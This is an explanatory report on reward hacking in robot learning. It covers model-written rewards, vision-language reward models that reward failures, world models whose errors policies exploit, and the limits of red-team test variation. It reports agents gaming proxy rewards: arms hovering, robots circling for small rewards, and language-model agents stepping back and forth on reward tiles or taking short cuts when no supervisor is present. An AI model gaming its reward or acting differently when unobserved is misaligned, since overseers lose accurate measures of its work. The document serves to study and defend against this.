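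The average hid the failure because it covered ten joints and the whole movement. A miss of 59 degrees (1.03 radians) that lasts for 30% of the movement adds only 1.03 × 0.3 / 10, or about 0.03 radians, to the average. To fail the test by itself, the joint would have had to miss by 8.3 radians, more than a full turn. A rule against falling didn't help either, since a robot with both feet on the ground is unlikely to fall. Bora recommends testing the largest error of the joints that matter and checking that the foot has left the ground. The log also showed that the schedule had raised the height seven times at the fastest rate allowed and never held it back. This was a clue that the test provided no information about skill, since nothing had failed it.

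A measure of foot height can increase even when the foot stays on the ground. During training, one such measure reached 61% to 69% of its target, but the foot never rose when the policy ran without the random variation that training adds to its actions. That variation was tipping the loaded foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre. Bora's fix was to count height only when the foot carries less than 1 newton.

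No change to the reward would have taught the robot this movement, because the reference movement was impossible. In the lifted pose, the robot's centre of mass was 21 centimetres to the side of the foot it stood on. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting positions and the exploration, but none got the robot to stand on one leg. Tilting the supporting leg in the reference by 20 degrees brought the centre of mass to within 2 centimetres of where it should be. Sending the repaired movement directly to the motors then kept the lifted foot off the ground throughout.

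Measurements can also mislead without any optimisation. In one of Bora's tests, a sideways push of 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88% of the robots, while a push of 2 metres per second from the same side knocked over only 50%. All the robots had started together, so each push hit them at the same point in their stride. Testing more robots this way would have made the results more precise without correcting the error. After Bora randomised the timing, falls among walking robots rose steadily with the size of the push, from 3% to 47%.

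### Rewards written by language models

Writing rewards by hand is slow, and people aren't especially good at it. In a survey cited in *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% considered the results less than optimal. Ma and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model, to write 16 candidate rewards from the simulator's source code and a description of the task. They trained a policy on each one, then gave GPT-4 the best candidate's results, including how each part of the reward had changed during training, and had it write 16 more. Each search had five such rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task.

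On 83% of 29 simulated tasks, the resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts. This was strong evidence that a model could write useful rewards. *RF-Agent* (2026), which organises the search as a tree, reports better results than earlier language-model methods on 17 simulated robot tasks.

However, *Eureka* selected candidate rewards using the benchmark's task score, such as whether a hand had completed a rotation, so it could discard any reward whose policy failed at the task. Designers of a new robot task often have no such score, and if they have a flawed one, the search will select rewards whose policies exploit its flaws.

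In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) tested tasks whose instructions describe a style of movement. They compared their own system, also called ROOT, with *Eureka* and Text2Reward, another method that writes reward code. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the language model. The table shows how accurately the trained robot performed each gait. The measure differs between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

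| Robot and gait | Eureka | Text2Reward | ROOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged Go2, trot | 79.6% | 78.1% | 86.8% |
| Four-legged Go2, pace | 74.9% | 77.5% | 78.4% |
| Four-legged Go2, canter | 0.8% | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| Ant, sideways crab crawl | 1.8% | 65.2% | 47.7% |
| Ant, forward spider creep | 1.0% | 15.9% | 35.5% |

*Eureka* did well on the trot and failed almost completely on the canter, a three-beat gait in which the legs land in a particular order. Training statistics can show that a robot is moving forward at the right speed, but they may not show which foot lands first. Sadikoglu and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot that earns a high reward for a "trot" by pulling itself along on its front legs. The table doesn't show whether the poor scores came from exploits like this or from policies that never learned to move properly. Each score also comes from one selected policy,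 so another search might give a different result.

Unlike *Eureka*, ROOT uses a second model to review videos of the trained robot and describe what is wrong, and it keeps a record of every reward it has tried. On the canter and the two ant gaits, removing the record lowered average accuracy from 51% to 11%, and removing the videos as well lowered it to 2%.

Language models make the same kinds of mistakes as people when they write rewards. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 for a reward in a grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. One of the rewards gave 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent walked in circles, much like the bicycle 28 years earlier, and reached the goal about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding, because the small rewards add up to outweigh the reward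 for finishing. The other common fault was misuse of the simulator's interface, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. It disappeared when the prompt described the interface fully.

On this task, success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across rewards that the model wrote for the same prompt, compared with 0.3 points across repeated training runs with one fixed reward. When the model revised its reward using the results of a short training run and a list of common faults, average success rose from 58% to 98%, about the same as with a hand-written reward. Much of the gain seems to have come from the list. In a stricter comparison, where the list and interface description were also provided for the first attempt, revision gave no statistically reliable benefit with any of three models. It also didn't clearly help on two simulated running tasks.

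An automatic warning for reward hacking was also unreliable. It went off when the shaped reward was high and the success rate was low, which also happens when a policy is still learning. In a small test on another grid task, the success rate rose from 71% to 100% after the researchers removed the warning.

Some model-written rewards fail through too much caution. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) prints a reward that Claude wrote for a walking humanoid. Leaving out the penalties, it is

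3.5 · tanh(v) · u · h + 1.0 · u + 0.8 · h + 0.5 · q

where v is forward speed and u, h and q score the robot's upright posture, heading and height. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 1. Standing perfectly still earns 2.3 per step, and walking well at 1 metre per second earns about 5. A beginner that stumbles forward at 0.3 metres per second, with u and h at 0.6, earns only 1.9 and risks a penalty of 8 for falling. Walking is still the best policy, but the first attempts at it score worse than standing still. If speed earned its reward without the multiplication by u and h, the stumbling robot would get 2.6 and have a reason to continue. The multiplication does have a purpose, since a plain reward for speed can favour falling forwards, as it did for Sims's towers.

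Language models can also write rewards for something that correlates with success but does not cause it, which is the causal variant of Goodhart's law. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) gives an example in which a language model made open scissors part of the reward, and argues that such plausible terms can obscure the real objective. Their plausibility also makes them easy for a human reviewer to miss.

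Even a reward that gets the task done may leave out how the robot should do it. In a 2025 student project at Stanford, a simulated arm trained on a model-written reward picked up and placed an object in 52% of trials. Keeping the policy close to a reference policy raised this to 93%, but the share of movements that the students counted as too jerky rose from 24% to 58%. The second policy might well be worse for handling a fragile object.

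Watching the robot would catch many of these problems, and ROOT's results suggest that a model can do some of the watching. But when Sadikoglu and colleagues had three video models rate the final policies, a policy trained on a language model's preferences averaged 3.9 out of 5 for its trot, although its measured accuracy at trotting was 0.0%.

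## Learned reward models and learned simulators as proxies

The video models that rated a failed trot at 3.9 out of 5 were used only to grade finished policies. Many robotics projects now use such scores as the reward, so training pushes the policy toward behaviour the model overrates. Others train policies inside a world model, which pushes them toward behaviour whose results the world model predicts too favourably.

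### How a vision-language model scores a robot

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. To use one as a reward model, developers give it frames from a rollout and the task instruction, and prompt it for a score. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used an open model, Qwen3-VL, with five evenly spaced frames from each rollout. The model output 1 if the robot had completed the task and 0 if not, and that digit was the reward. Using the full video, prompting for reasons or using a model four times larger produced policies that were no better and mostly worse.

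Other designs use finer scores. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 1, for no relevant change, to 5, for a perfect result. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains three separate models. One identifies which of two frames is closer to the goal, one estimates progress in steps of 10%, and one classifies the task as complete or incomplete.

A reward model can fail to reward a success (a false negative) or reward a failure (a false positive). Suppose it rewards a success with probability t and some particular failure with probability f. A policy that always succeeds earns t on average, and one that always fails in that way earns f, so success remains the better policy as long as t is larger. A model that misses 85% of successes but never rewards a failure still favours the right behaviour. It makes learning slow, though, because a policy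 that succeeds in one attempt out of 20 gets a reward about once in 130 attempts.

False positives are worse than false negatives because training makes them more common. A reward model that rewards 5% of all failures may reward one kind of failure nearly every time. If the policy finds that kind of failure and can repeat it easily, training will reinforce it until it appears in most rollouts.

### A nut that never reaches the peg

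Gumbsch and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg, using only the model's scores as the reward. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but the arm never completed the task. The model often gave a score of 1 while the arm was still picking up the nut.

To measure the problem, the researchers cut three successful demonstrations into clips that ended at different moments. With the original instruction, the model rewarded 5.3% of the clips that ended before the nut was in place, about nine times the rate for clips that ended with it in place (0.6%). The model also scored every time step in this experiment, so the arm could collect rewards repeatedly without finishing. The researchers chose this setup to make the effect easy to see. Their other experiments scored each rollout once, at the end.

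Their repair, Demo2Reward, changes only the instruction. A second vision-language model sees a demonstration, the current instruction and examples of wrong scores, and writes a new instruction. The new version replaces the old one if it does better on the clips by this measure:

share of unfinished clips scored 0 + 0.01 × share of finished clips scored 1

The small weight makes false positives count heavily. An instruction that recognises every success but also rewards 1% of unfinished clips scores 0.99 + 0.01 = 1, the same as an instruction that never rewards anything. Searches often got stuck at that useless solution, so the researchers ran ten searches of 100 steps for each task and kept the best result.

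| Task | Finished clips rewarded, before | Finished clips rewarded, after | Unfinished clips rewarded, before | Unfinished clips rewarded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut onto peg | 0.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Can into container | 100% | 68.8% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Box pulled with a stick | 0% | 41.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Square nut onto square peg | 33.3% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 0% |

The repaired reward for the first task still misses 85% of successes, but the repaired instructions raised success rates by up to 40% across four simulated tasks, including this one. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher with the repaired instruction than with the original. This was roughly the success rate of a policy trained on what the researchers treated as the true reward. That reward was also a proxy, since it checked only whether the gripper holding the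 lid was within a few centimetres of a target position.

The zeros in the last column come from clips of successful demonstrations, so they cover only the unfinished states that a competent robot passes through. Some of the new instructions describe the task strangely. One alternative for closing a box tests whether the gripper has lifted the box and a green dot is visible on top, without mentioning the lid. Policies trained with it did about as well as the others, perhaps because training started from a policy that imitated demonstrations. A policy that explored more widely might learn to earn the reward by lifting an open box.

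### How accurate the scores are on real robots

To test reward models on real robots, Lee and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,831 examples covering 14 types of robot. Each example pairs a video and an instruction with a human-checked score from 1 to 5. Public robot datasets contain mostly successes, so they created failures from these by changing a video's instruction or cutting the video short. For instance, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial failure if the new instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf. They also added a second dataset of real failures that people had scored.

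Lee and colleagues tested 22 models, most of them from 2025, so the ranking is out of date. Their own 8-billion-parameter model, which they had trained on similar examples, did best, with an average error of 0.67 points. GPT-5 had an average error of 0.81, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained for robotics, had one of 0.91. Accuracy also varied widely between sets of videos. GPT-5's average error was 0.28 on one set and 1.37 on another.

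Some individual mistakes were large. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that had left a drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that had opened it. When asked, it described the gripper in the first video as closing around the handle and pulling. It also gave full marks to a robot that held a toy monkey above a towel instead of putting it down, much as the human judges in 2017 had accepted a hovering claw.

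Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm with different sources of reward. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Policies trained with the more accurate model did much better. In simulation, too, accuracy on held-out rollouts correlated with the success of the trained policy (r = 0.83). But average error is only a rough guide, because it treats scoring a success too low and scoring a failure too high as equally bad. Suppose half the rollouts in a test set are successes, which should score 5, and half are complete failures, which should score 1. A model that scores every success as 3 and every failure as 1 has an average error of 1, yet training on it would still favour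 success. A model that is exact except for scoring one failure in 50 as 5 has an average error of only 0.04, but the policy can get as much reward from those failures as from success.

Accuracy also may not carry over to new settings. When Gumbsch and colleagues used RoboReward 8B on their simulated tasks, no policy succeeded consistently, whether they rescaled the scores, left them unchanged or reduced them to pass or fail. They suspect that a model trained on videos of real robots transfers poorly to simulated ones.

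Conversely, an inaccurate reward model can be useful if the policy has little freedom to exploit it. Wu and colleagues' progress estimates fell within 20 percentage points of the reference, the share of the video that had elapsed, only 51% of the time. Policies trained with these estimates still outperformed policies trained by imitation alone, both in simulation and on four real tasks. On the real tasks, the estimates only set the weight of each piece of recorded behaviour during imitation, so the policy couldn't search for scenes that the model overrated.

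### When an imperfect simulator is exploitable

World models predict events that would never happen in reality. According to *VLAW* (2026), they tend to predict success too often because most of their training data shows successful demonstrations. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) reports that they have particular trouble with near misses, where a small error in the action makes the real robot fail. *WoVR* (2026) gives an example in which the predicted video shows a successful grasp, but the real robot fails when it makes the same movements.

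*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem by adapting Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable rewards. The reward stays fixed, but the world model and reality can differ in what follows from each action. The pair is exploitable if one policy has a higher expected reward than another in the world model but a lower one in reality. Suppose policy A actually grasps a box 80% of the time and policy B never does, but the world model predicts 70% for A and 100% for B. Training in the world model would then select B.

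The main theorem shows that this is nearly unavoidable. Suppose the set of policies includes all small changes to the action probabilities of at least one policy, and that returns vary across policies both in the model and in reality. Then the pair is exploitable unless the ranking of policies by return is exactly the same in both.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the predicted return and lowers the real one, the policies before and after it are the reversed pair. If no such change exists, the two returns always rise in the same directions, which implies that they rank all policies the same way. The theorem also holds among policies whose returns are within any fixed distance of the best, so looking only at good policies doesn't help.

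Skalse and colleagues' proof doesn't carry over directly to world models. A policy's return is linear in the reward, but a change in an action's outcome also changes every later state, so its effects multiply. Every exploitable world model can be recast as a hackable reward, but not every hackable reward can be recast as an exploitable world model. For example, suppose a robot's reward depends only on which button it presses. A designer can still reward the wrong button, but no error in the model of the robot's surroundings will change the ranking of policies that ignore those surroundings.

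The two problems also differ when there are finitely many policies. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues proved that a safe and useful proxy then exists. The new paper makes a small correction to that result, which fails when the policies' occupancy measures all lie on one line, as they always do when there are only two policies. For world models, the paper gives a counterexample showing that there is no such guarantee.

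Like hackability, exploitability doesn't measure the damage. The paper therefore also asks when a model can't reverse two policies by more than some amount ε in both rankings. Let rewards run from 0 to 1 per step, and let δ be the model's largest error, over all states and actions, in the probability of any set of next states. Reversals larger than ε are impossible if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than

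H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With a 1% error and ε equal to one step's full reward, H is 11 steps, or about one second for a robot that takes ten commands per second. The discount of 0.995 that Christiano and colleagues used has an effective horizon of 200 steps. The same guarantee over that horizon would require an error below about 0.0025%. Doubling the horizon requires cutting the model's error to roughly a quarter.

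No current video model could meet that standard. δ is the largest error over all states, and a model that generates camera images will get some states completely wrong. When ε is small, this reduces the safe horizon to barely more than one step. The theory also applies only to finitely many states and actions. In practice, it is useful for showing how quickly the danger grows as rollouts get longer.

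### The box that jumped into the hand

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a real Unitree G1 humanoid to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. They recorded 16.5 hours of varied, unscripted movement on the robot, trained a world model on the recordings, and trained the policy entirely inside that model. The reward came from a network trained on frames that people had labelled.

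When the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose, the simulated box jumped into its grasp. In another rollout, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it. The paper doesn't explain the jump, but a correlation in the recordings is a plausible cause. If an arm in a lifting pose was usually holding the box, a network that predicts the next frame could learn to put the box there. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a causal failure.

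To fix this, the researchers ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, where the box obeys ordinary physics, and added recordings of the runs to the training data. They then updated the world model and trained a new reward network. They did this seven times, collecting 0.2 to 1 hour of data per round and 4.4 hours in all. In the published comparisons, the patched model no longer makes the box jump or slide.

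The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, without training on the real robot. A policy that imitated demonstrations managed 7 of 10, so the advantage over imitation is unproven. The patches probably mattered a great deal, because a policy that relied on the box jumping into its hand would have been very unlikely to lift a real one. However, the reported comparisons don't include a policy trained in the unpatched model.

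Fixing errors in the world model doesn't fix flaws in the reward. In another of the paper's tasks, a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a goal. One policy, trained with a standard method called PPO, repeatedly approached the cube and backed away to collect small rewards, much like the circling bicycle. Longer training rollouts stopped this without any change to the simulated physics.

### Training the video model itself

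Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve world models. The video generator then takes the place of the policy, and a reward model scores its videos. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, trained such generators on robot tasks using two general-purpose video scorers, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex. They found four recurring ways in which a poor video could get a good score:

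- Blur, shadows or an object in the way hid physical errors.
- The robot moved very little, which left fewer chances for a visible mistake.
- The background lost detail, so there was less to get wrong.
- The video matched the prompt on the surface but showed something physically impossible.

A video with a hidden error scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality, and one with a simplified background scored 0.80. The other two examples, which scored 2.8 and 3 out of 5, are less convincing. Li and colleagues also report that the reward mostly fluctuated within a narrow range during training. These examples show that the scorers miss some flaws, but they don't show a proxy rising steadily while quality falls, as the nut experiment did.

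The proposed replacement makes a vision-language model check its evidence. It first describes 32 frames without seeing the instruction, which makes it less likely to report what was supposed to happen, as Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did with the drawer. It separately turns the instruction into a fixed list of requirements and compares the two. It then re-examines doubtful frames with help from a motion tracker and checks its list for omissions. Finally, a formula combines scores for the task (T), physics (P) and visual quality (V):

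reward = (0.7T + 0.2P + 0.1V) · (0.5 + 0.5P)

This formula alone would give a reward of 0.3 to a tidy, plausible video of a robot failing its task, and as little as 0.05 to an ugly one. A final rule therefore sets the reward to zero if the evidence shows that the task failed or if something essential can't be seen.

That rule matters because the training method compares each video's score with the average for videos made from the same prompt, then divides the difference by the standard deviation. If four failed videos score 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first is 1.7 standard deviations above average, and training strongly favours it. Multiplying all four scores by ten would give the same result. If all four score zero, they provide no training signal.

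The researchers tested the system on 60 clips that deserved no reward and 20 that showed some progress. Without the final rule, it rewarded 48 of the 60. With the rule, it rewarded none of the 60 and still gave credit to all 20 that showed progress. With a different underlying model, the rule reduced the number of undeserving clips rewarded from 51 to 3. VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex gave all 80 clips positive scores, so their result on the 60 shows only that they never gave a zero.

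These figures probably overstate the system's performance, because the researchers had used the same clips while developing it through 16 versions and the labels came from software instead of people. In a separate test, the model that had produced the rewards also judged them, and it rated 99% reasonable. Training with the new reward raised three video models' scores on questions about robot tasks by 0.8 to 3.1 points out of 100. That training also used a new exploration method, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they still need matched training runs to compare rewards. They haven't yet shown that the improved videos lead to better control of a robot.

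### Does patching converge?

The theorem above implies that patching a world model is unlikely to remove every exploit. The patched model is still imperfect, so unless it happens to rank all policies correctly, it will still rank some pair in the wrong order. But these reversals can shrink as the model improves, and developers may not need to remove them all.

Suppose a policy that really does the task has a predicted return of 0.8. Training will favor an exploit only if its predicted return is higher than 0.8, so developers can leave the other faults unpatched. Patching can therefore succeed after a limited number of rounds, as it seems to have done on the G1. It should be harder for difficult tasks, because if the best policy the robot can learn for really doing the task returns only 0.3, many more faults will offer a higher predicted return. Success can also be temporary, because a stronger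 training method may reach faults that the earlier one missed, and a new task gives value to states that nobody had reason to check.

The G1 data don't show whether the process converged. The researchers collected less data in the last two rounds than in the fifth, but hours of recording don't measure how many exploits remained. To measure convergence, they would have to train a fresh policy after each round, run it on the real robot, and report how far its real return fell below the predicted one.

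Several other projects keep patching the world model throughout training. *WoVR* refines it as the policy changes, because the new policy takes actions that the model has seen less often. *World-VLA-Loop* feeds rollouts from each updated policy back into the model, and *VLAW* adds real successes and failures at every iteration. Repeated patching makes sense if each patch can shift the policy towards a new fault, but then developers can't treat the simulator as finished.

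Running an exploit on hardware can also be dangerous. Reaching for a box that doesn't jump is harmless, but a policy that exploits a missing collision might drive the arm into the table. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing people pairs of imagined rollouts and asking which looks more realistic. Asking which is better at the task could reinforce an exploit, because if the model lets an agent pass through a wall, people may choose the rollout that takes this short cut.

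Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested the idea on small puzzles, using a program that knew the true rules to answer in place of people. In mazes of 20 by 20 squares, 1,600 answers raised the share of moves the model predicted correctly from 87.9% to 94.9% when the questions focused on places where several copies of the model disagreed. Accuracy reached only 93.2% when the questions covered all places equally. In a box-pushing puzzle, the same approach left the model worse than before, apparently because updates overwrote what it had already learned. Patching a model can therefore create new faults. Even a 5% error rate would mean about 80 wrong moves in a 20 by 20 maze with every square open, and any of them might let an agent pass through a wall.

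*HaWMPO* (2026) leaves the world model's faults in place and trains a second network to estimate how unreliable each predicted rollout is, so that doubtful rollouts count for less in training. This improved results on a simulated robot benchmark. The second network learns from hand-chosen warning signs, such as inconsistent depth, and the paper acknowledges that these may not cover every kind of false prediction. The policy can still gain from any false prediction that the second network fails to flag.

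## Why varying prompts and test scenes misses reward failures

The researchers who trained the humanoid did not discover that their simulated box could jump until a policy had learned to rely on it. Developers would rather find such faults earlier. One common tool is test variation, in which they change a fixed policy's instructions, its scenes or the disturbances it meets, and record where it fails. This finds many faults in policies but is poorly suited to finding faults in rewards. How well it finds reward faults depends on when the tests take place and how the tester measures success.

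### Two searches

Test variation is a search over inputs. The policy π stays the same, and the tester looks for an input x, such as an instruction or an arrangement of objects, that makes it do badly:

find x such that success(π, x) is low

Training is a search over policies. The reward stays the same, and the algorithm looks for a policy with a high proxy return:

find π such that J̃(π) is high

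Demonstrating a specification failure requires two policies, one with a higher proxy return but a lower true return than the other. Changing the prompt or test scene can't supply the second policy. Suppose an engineer has a claw that imitates human grasps and plans to train it further on human ratings of its videos. Varying the ball's size, its colour and the lighting may reveal that the claw misses small balls. But the claw won't hover in front of the camera in these tests, because nothing in its training so far has favoured hovering.

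The two faults also need different repairs. Extra demonstrations with small balls should fix the misses, but they won't stop later training from producing the hover, because the people rating the videos still can't tell hovering from grasping.

### What input search finds in robots

Instructions are easy to vary. In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o an image of a robot's surroundings and had it write instructions for a task the robot had already learned. A program used the simulator's state to check whether the robot succeeded. Instructions that caused failures could then serve as examples in the prompt for another round.

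On one benchmark, a policy called 3D-Diffuser succeeded 90% of the time with the original instructions and 53% with the new ones. On a second, its success rate fell from 79% to 3%. OpenVLA, a much larger model, picked up a Coke can in 76% of trials with the standard instruction and 31% with the new ones. Some failures came from ordinary instructions. 3D-Diffuser could open a drawer when told to open it, but never when told to "grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself".

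Newer policies have the same weakness. Watts and Cui (2026) report in *Rephrase Before You Act* that the policy π0.5 turned on a simulated stove every time when told to "switch on the stove", but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". They tested hundreds of pairs of wordings without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. The drop from 100% to 2%, with 50 scenes per wording, is too large to be explained that way.

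Watts and Cui also searched for the wording that worked best. For an older policy, π0, the best wordings shrank the gap in success between tasks with familiar and unfamiliar object names from 21 points to 3, so the robot could often do the task when the instruction was reworded. A language model then turned the results into 10 to 20 rules for rewriting instructions. On 12 tasks not used to produce the rules, rewriting difficult or naturally worded instructions raised success by 16% to 27% in relative terms, without changing the policy.

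An average over a few rewordings can hide this kind of fault. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) describes a test with reworded object names and heavier objects. SmolVLA's success rate fell from 71% to 12%, with the extra weight accounting for at most 8 points of the drop. π0.5's average success rate stayed within 5 points of its original level in every version of the test. π0.5 would have seemed robust from this test alone, but a search for bad wordings found the hot plate.

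Researchers can search scenes in the same way. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated scene by 25 numbers, which set the positions of objects, the camera and the light, along with some colours. An optimiser looks for scenes in which the policy often fails. It also favours scenes that produce unusual activity inside the policy's network, so that it doesn't keep finding the same failure. A version of π0.5 that succeeded 98% of the time on the standard tasks succeeded 38% of the time in a sample of the scenes this search had found. Further training on the policy's own successful runs in other such scenes raised this to 82%.

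Other failures are so rare that random testing is impractical. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to stand, and a typical one fell once in 110,000 episodes. They used data from earlier in training, when the humanoid fell more often, to train a second network to predict which starting poses lead to a fall. Testing the poses with the highest predicted risk produced a fall after about 33 episodes. This search took six minutes of computing, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, while random testing would have taken about three days.

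None of these failures was a reward failure. The policies in the instruction and scene tests had learned from demonstrations, so they had no reward to hack. The humanoid had learned from a reward, but that reward was for standing without falling, so a fall scored badly on the proxy as well as on the intended goal.

### The argument

The argument that test variation misses reward failures has five premises:

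1. Test variation samples a fixed policy, while a specification failure belongs to the reward and the training.
2. Before optimisation, the proxy and the true reward largely agree on what the policy does.
3. An exploit can be vanishingly rare at first and still be easy to learn.
4. Behaviour can change suddenly, so trends in earlier tests mislead.
5. A tester who scores rollouts with the proxy records the exploit as a success.

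Each premise has exceptions, and they determine when the conclusion holds.

### A clean test covers only the policy tested

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each test, independently. The chance of N clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p ≈ 3/N

After 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. The humanoid falls once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall. That is more episodes than it took to train the humanoid, which was fewer than 300,000.

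The bound applies only to the policy tested, in the kind of scene used for the tests. Another week of training produces a different policy. The old bound may still be a reasonable guide for ordinary failures, such as falls, because more training will probably make them rarer, but more training makes exploits more common.

A specification failure can show up in the trained policy, where a test can reveal it. OpenAI's team noticed the hovering claw, and Bora noticed the humanoid's twisted waist, by examining trained policies. In both cases, training had already found the failure, and the tests only displayed it. That may be good enough in a simulator, where a developer can train a policy, look at it and throw it away. It is a worse plan for a robot that learns on hardware, or when a training run is very expensive.

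Uesato and colleagues' method, which uses earlier policies to predict the failures of a later one, is unlikely to solve this problem because it assumes that the earlier policies fail in related ways, only more often. Exploits tend to be rarer in earlier policies, or absent. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulator, a predictor trained on the small networks would have had no examples of a car blocking the ramp.

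Test variation is much better at finding goal misgeneralisation, where the reward is sound. Rogero cites a model that learned to detect pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognising which hospital a scan came from, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. By the definitions used here, this is closer to misgeneralisation, although Rogero counts it as reward hacking. Testing the model on scans from new hospitals exposes the problem.

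### Agreement before training

Designers usually keep a proxy reward because it matches their goal on the behaviour they have seen, and the correlation-based definition of reward hacking requires this match. If they then test a policy that still behaves that way, the proxy and true rewards will mostly agree.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests language models that navigate small grid worlds described in text. The agent receives a visible reward, while the experimenters keep a hidden score of what they actually want. In one world, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track and earns points for stepping onto arrow tiles. Before training, four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters did badly on both measures. After reinforcement learning on the visible reward, they stepped back and forth over one arrow tile. The two largest had visible rewards of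 about 22 and hidden scores near 0, whereas completing laps gives a hidden score of about 50.

Testing these models before training would have shown that the agents were incompetent, but it would not have revealed the exploit, even to a tester who could see the hidden score. This is weaker evidence for the premise than it looks, because we learn little from an agent that does badly on every measure about whether the measures agree on good behaviour.

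Some proxies are visibly wrong from the start. Gumbsch and colleagues, for example, found a fault in a nut-and-peg reward by scoring clips of demonstrations. Their check varied the behaviour shown to the reward model, whereas test variation changes the scenes given to a policy. Scoring recorded behaviour takes little effort and catches faults in behaviour close to what the demonstrators did, but it can't catch faults in behaviour that no recording contains. The premise therefore holds best for the faults that remain after such a check.

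### Rare at first and easy to learn

Suppose that at each of ten moments, the claw can move towards the ball or towards the line between the ball and the camera, and that it must move towards the line every time to hover convincingly. If a policy that imitates people makes that choice with probability 0.2 at each moment, independently, the full hover appears with probability 0.2¹⁰, or in about one rollout in ten million.

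Now suppose each of these choices makes the picture look slightly more like a grasp and earns one point. Any one choice appears in a fifth of all rollouts, and those rollouts score a point more on average than the rest. A batch of 100 rollouts contains about 20 examples of each choice, so training can make each one more likely even if no rollout contains all ten. Once each choice has a probability of 0.95, the full hover appears in about 60% of rollouts (0.95¹⁰).

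| Probability of each choice | Average proxy reward | Rollouts with the full exploit | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 1 in 10 million | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1 in 170,000 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 62% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% | Almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% | Almost 100% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% | Almost 100% |

The example depends on the reward for partial progress. If a full hover earned all ten points and anything less earned nothing, the initial push towards each choice would be about 200,000 times weaker in a simple model of training, where the log-odds of each choice change in proportion to their effect on the expected reward. Training would almost never find the exploit, so missing it in a test would do little harm.

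Designers often reward partial progress, as Popov and colleagues did for their brick-stacking arm. Many learned reward models also give higher scores to scenes that look closer to success. Both kinds of reward can make a long exploit as easy to learn as the intended task.

Other exploits are short enough to find in advance. If an exploit needs only two choices, each with probability 0.2, it appears in 4% of rollouts, so 100 rollouts will almost certainly include it. The back-and-forth movement in the grid world was this kind of exploit, since the models discovered it almost immediately in training.

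A tester could also look for the separate choices that make up the failure, which are common from the start, but would first have to work out which behaviour earns a high reward to know which choices to look for. A single movement towards the camera line is harmless, and nobody would count such movements without already suspecting that ten of them make a hover.

### Sudden changes

The phase transition in the traffic simulator is one reason not to extrapolate from earlier tests. The ten-choice example shows that an exploit can also seem to appear suddenly when learning is smooth. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 rollouts when the agent makes each of the ten choices with probability 0.2, then repeats the test at 0.3 and 0.4. The expected number of full hovers is at most about 0.1 each time, so the tester will probably see none and conclude that the trend is flat. By the time the probability reaches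 0.9, the hover appears in about a third of rollouts. The proxy reward rises steadily throughout, so training appears to be going well.

Early results can also make a remedy look better than it is. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's grid worlds, taking a short cut lowers the visible reward only when a supervisor is present, but it always lowers the hidden score. The researchers tried a prompt that told the model to consider unexplored areas and question whether the obvious move was best. The model explored more at first, then settled on the same short cut as before, so a developer who compared the two prompts early in training might have concluded that the new one worked.

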